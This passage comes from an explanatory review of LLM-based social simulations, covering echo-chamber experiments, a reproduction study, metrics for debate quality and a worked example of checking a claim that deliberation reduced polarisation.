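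Interaction can increase such differences. In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played together, each responding to the other's moves. But interaction reduced the effect for DeepSeek.

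The same problem arises when agents exchange opinions. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) identified seven design choices for a simulated social network. These allowed 1,024 combinations, so they ran 595 simulations with randomly drawn choices. The choice of model had the largest effect on how far agents moved towards consensus, but it explained only about 9% of the variation between runs. A biased news account in the network had no measurable effect. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that how well agents reproduced known social effects depended on the model and the prompt's wording, but not on the number of agents.

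### An echo chamber with five features varied

In their first paper, Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents discussing the regulation of advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, active agents read their neighbours' recent posts and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Every agent's stance stayed fixed, so the experiment measured who interacted with whom, not whether anyone changed their mind. The researchers ran each setting 30 times. The table gives the share of GPT-5.2 agents' reposts and replies that went to an agent on the same side.

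| Feature | Settings | Same-side share |
|---|---|---|
| Links between like-minded agents | Few, more, most | 46%, 54%, 54% |
| Agents in the best-connected positions | Opponents, supporters, a mixture or random | 69% to 76% |
| Chance of being active in a round | 30% or 50% | No significant change |
| Memory | 2 or 4 rounds | No significant change |
| Posts in the feed | 5 or 10 | 54%, 57% |

When changing a setting changes the result, the interpretation depends on the claim being tested. The number of links between like-minded agents is part of the theory of echo chambers, so varying it shows where the claim holds. Here, most interactions stayed within one side only when the network had enough of these links. Ye and colleagues treat feed size as an implementation detail that should not decide the conclusion, although real platforms also choose feed sizes.

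The networks in the second row had the same intended level of like-minded links as the middle network in the first row, yet their same-side shares were at least 15 points higher, even when positions were random. This gap is larger than any effect within a row, so some other property of the networks or the set-up probably matters.

Some of these findings did not hold in the follow-up, where the chance of being active had a significant effect for GPT-5.2 and feed size did not. Memory length still made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, but it did for the other three models. Changing the personas from bullets to prose shifted a measure of sorting by 0.19 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On this measure, 0 means random mixing and 1 means contact only within camps. Even a finding that some choice makes no difference may therefore apply only to the model and set-up tested.

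### Repeating an earlier simulation

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* divides a simulation into an environment, agents, an engine that schedules the agents' turns, and an evaluation, so that researchers can change one part at a time. The paper tests this on an echo-chamber simulation that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The table compares the changes in the original simulation with the averages of five new runs on three kinds of network. In a scale-free network a few agents have very many links, and in a small-world network most links are local.

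| Change from start to end (original, then repeat) | Scale-free | Small-world | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of beliefs | +0.58, +0.59 | +0.58, +0.52 | +0.94, +0.46 |
| Correlation between neighbours' beliefs | +0.67, +0.58 | +0.40, +0.30 | +0.49, +0.35 |
| Disagreement between neighbours | −0.47, −0.36 | −0.19, +0.02 | +0.16, +0.05 |

The scale-free result held up well, but the fall in disagreement disappeared in the small-world network, and the rise in variance halved in the random network. The original code also produced different numbers from the published ones, so the translation into a new framework was not the only cause of the differences.

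The researchers then changed individual parts of the scale-free simulation. The echo chamber still formed when agents used a Twitter-like platform instead of reading one another's opinions directly, with variance rising from 2.13 to 2.99 and the correlation between neighbours ending at 0.41. When the researchers removed the reminder of each agent's own previous belief, variance ended at 2.70 and the correlation at 0.30. When they kept the reminder but simplified the agents' memory, variance ended at 2.64 and the correlation at 0.19.

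Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B had a more serious effect. The agents still polarised, with variance rising to 2.61, but the correlation was −0.11, so neighbours no longer held similar beliefs and there was no echo chamber. A study that used only GPT-4o-mini could easily have attributed the echo chamber to the network alone, when it also depended on the model.

### Measuring how a debate unfolds

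A robust outcome can still come from a poor discussion, for example if every agent follows the first speaker. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the discussion as well as its outcome. Agents state a position from −2 to +2 in each round, and a language model scores the quality of their reasoning from 0 to 1. All the measures below except balance give more weight to better-reasoned moves.

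- Engagement is the average size of an agent's change of position from one round to the next.
- Responsiveness is how often an agent moves closer to the average position the others held in the previous round. If the others averaged +1, a move from −2 to −1 counts.
- Asymmetry of influence starts by counting how often other agents move closer to each agent's previous position. It converts the counts into shares *p* and equals 1 − *H* ÷ log *A*, where *H* is −Σ *p* log *p* and *A* is the number of agents. Equal shares give 0, and one agent with all the influence gives 1. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.42.
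- Balance is (1 − largest one-round fall in spread ÷ total fall) × (1 − reversals ÷ (*T* − 2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and a reversal is a switch between narrowing and widening. If the standard deviation goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, balance is 0.67. If the whole fall happens in one round, it is 0.

When one agent sabotaged the debate by dominating it as instructed, the influence score worsened by 83% and the other three measures by 26% to 34%. But the measures need to be read together. The balance formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a debate in which no agent changes its opinion, because the spread never falls.

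Pitre and colleagues also compared the measures with human preferences. Three people chose the better deliberation in each of 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 pairs on politics. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the majority across four choices of model; guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
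| A language model's overall verdict | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% |
| Even influence | 70–76% | 65–70% |
| All process measures combined | 72–75% | 70–74% |

Consensus matched people's judgments barely better than guessing, which is a good reason not to treat it as a sign of quality. The advantage of the process measures is harder to assess. The instructions asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so some of their agreement with the measures was built in. With 60 pairs, a score of 73% also has a margin of error of about 11 points. Pitre and colleagues warn that the measures do not show that an outcome is correct or unbiased.

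### Good transcripts from rooms where nobody moved

Jang and colleagues scored transcripts of their Korean policy debates with a similar aim. Two AI judges applied an index that political scientists developed for coding contributions to a debate, and recorded whether each message answered an earlier point. The researchers compared ten ordinary rooms with 30 rooms in which agents had received or argued a starting position and none had changed sides.

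| Average score | Ordinary rooms | Rooms where nobody moved |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that changed sides | 47% | 0% |
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appeal to the common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Response to earlier points (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents that gave reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

The rooms where no agent changed its position scored at least as well on every measure except the common good. Their higher score for respect may just reflect continuing disagreement, since the judges gave credit for acknowledging counterarguments, and agents that all drift to one side have fewer to acknowledge. The small differences in the justification scores mean little, because the judges agreed only weakly on them (a kappa of 0.27) and two human annotators agreed even less (0.19).

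This isn't necessarily a fault in the index, since a person can listen carefully, answer every objection and reasonably keep the same view. But we can't conclude from a thoughtful transcript that discussion changed anyone's mind. Engagement and responsiveness would separate these two kinds of room, because both are zero when nobody changes their view. They could still be high for sealed monologues if the agents happened to drift towards one another's average.

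### Three uses and the evidence they need

How much checking a study needs depends on what someone wants to use it for.

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Describing how given models behave together | Matched controls, repeated runs, and several wordings and formats for each named model |
| Predicting a public's opinion change | The same checks, plus a match with real groups on starting opinions, size of change and response to arguments, using topics the researchers did not tune the simulation on |
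| Collecting arguments for people to read | A comparison with arguments that real people make, and a check on facts and omissions |

Simulations are easiest to defend when they are used to describe the models themselves, because this needs no comparison with humans. Some patterns also persist when the prompt wording changes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested five introductions to its prompt on three models. Agents followed the majority along the same S-shaped curve each time, although the group's tipping point moved somewhat. The main objection is that such findings may not apply once a model is replaced. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks researchers to define the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and for this use the first condition should be the model's name and version.

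The most encouraging evidence on prediction comes from research on consumer confidence rather than deliberation. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) compared simulated consumer confidence with real data. The average error was between 3.6 and 4.8 index points across four model families, and rewording the prompt changed it by at most 0.006 points, so a simulation can evidently be both stable and fairly close to reality. But predicting how households feel about the economy is a different task from predicting how citizens respond to opposing arguments. On the Korean reactor poll, all six models missed the panel's final opinion, so robustness alone clearly does not make a prediction accurate. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that people may still use such simulators to guide policy when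 researchers have checked only that the text is plausible.

Jang and colleagues think collecting arguments is a more promising use of simulated debates. A reader can judge an argument on its merits, so it matters less if the agents' votes don't match the public's. In their debates, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first message and 4.1 by the end, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. However, their surveys recorded people's opinions and not their arguments, so they could not test whether agents raised the points that real Koreans would. Agents with similar backgrounds also answer far more uniformly than people do, so a concern that only a few people have could be missing from every transcript, and a reader could not tell. To be worth running, a debate should also produce a better collection of arguments than asking one model for the strongest arguments on each side, which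 takes much less computation.

### Reviewing a claim about polarisation

Suppose 60 groups of six agents, all running on one model, spend three rounds discussing whether their country should admit more immigrants. Each agent privately rates the proposal from 1 to 7 before and after the discussion. The average variance within groups falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the study reports that "deliberation reduced polarisation by 40%".

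A reviewer should first note that the 40% fall is in the variance. The standard deviation fell by 23%, from 1.58 to 1.22. Lower variance also does not guarantee that opposing camps moved closer together. If six agents' ratings change from 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 to 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 6, the variance falls from 4.67 to 4, but the two camps' averages remain 4 points apart. The reviewer therefore needs the individual ratings, and should also check whether the group averages moved towards the model's default view.

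The matched control comes next, with the same instructions as the debates and the same access to earlier ratings. Before looking at the results, the reviewer decides that the claim will stand only if at least half of the reported fall, or 0.5, depends on other agents' messages.

Suppose the variance in the control falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Reading other agents' messages then accounts for a fall of only 0.1. Resampling whole groups gives a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.3 for this effect, which excludes 0.5, so the claim fails. The variance of the agents' ratings did fall by 40%, but most of that fall would have happened without deliberation.

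If the variance in the control had instead stayed near 2.5, the reviewer would next do a robustness audit, asking for reworded prompts, personas in another format, a different memory length, other models, and runs without any instruction to reach agreement. The reviewer would also ask for debates that stop at consensus to be run to a fixed limit. When Shao made that change in the card puzzle, consensus rose only slightly, from 86% to 87% in chat mode and from 96% to 100% in reasoning mode.

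Ye and colleagues suggest setting the criteria in advance here too, then classifying the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. If the fall disappeared when the personas were rewritten as bulleted lists, the claim would be implementation-sensitive. If the fall appeared only in groups that started evenly divided, the claim would be scope-limited, and the study could still report it for those groups.

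The study needs a comparison with people only if it claims that citizens would respond in the same way. The reviewer would then look for records of real groups discussing the same proposal. If the variance of opinion in those groups fell by 5%, the simulation's 40% fall would be wrong as a prediction about people, even if it held for every model and every wording.
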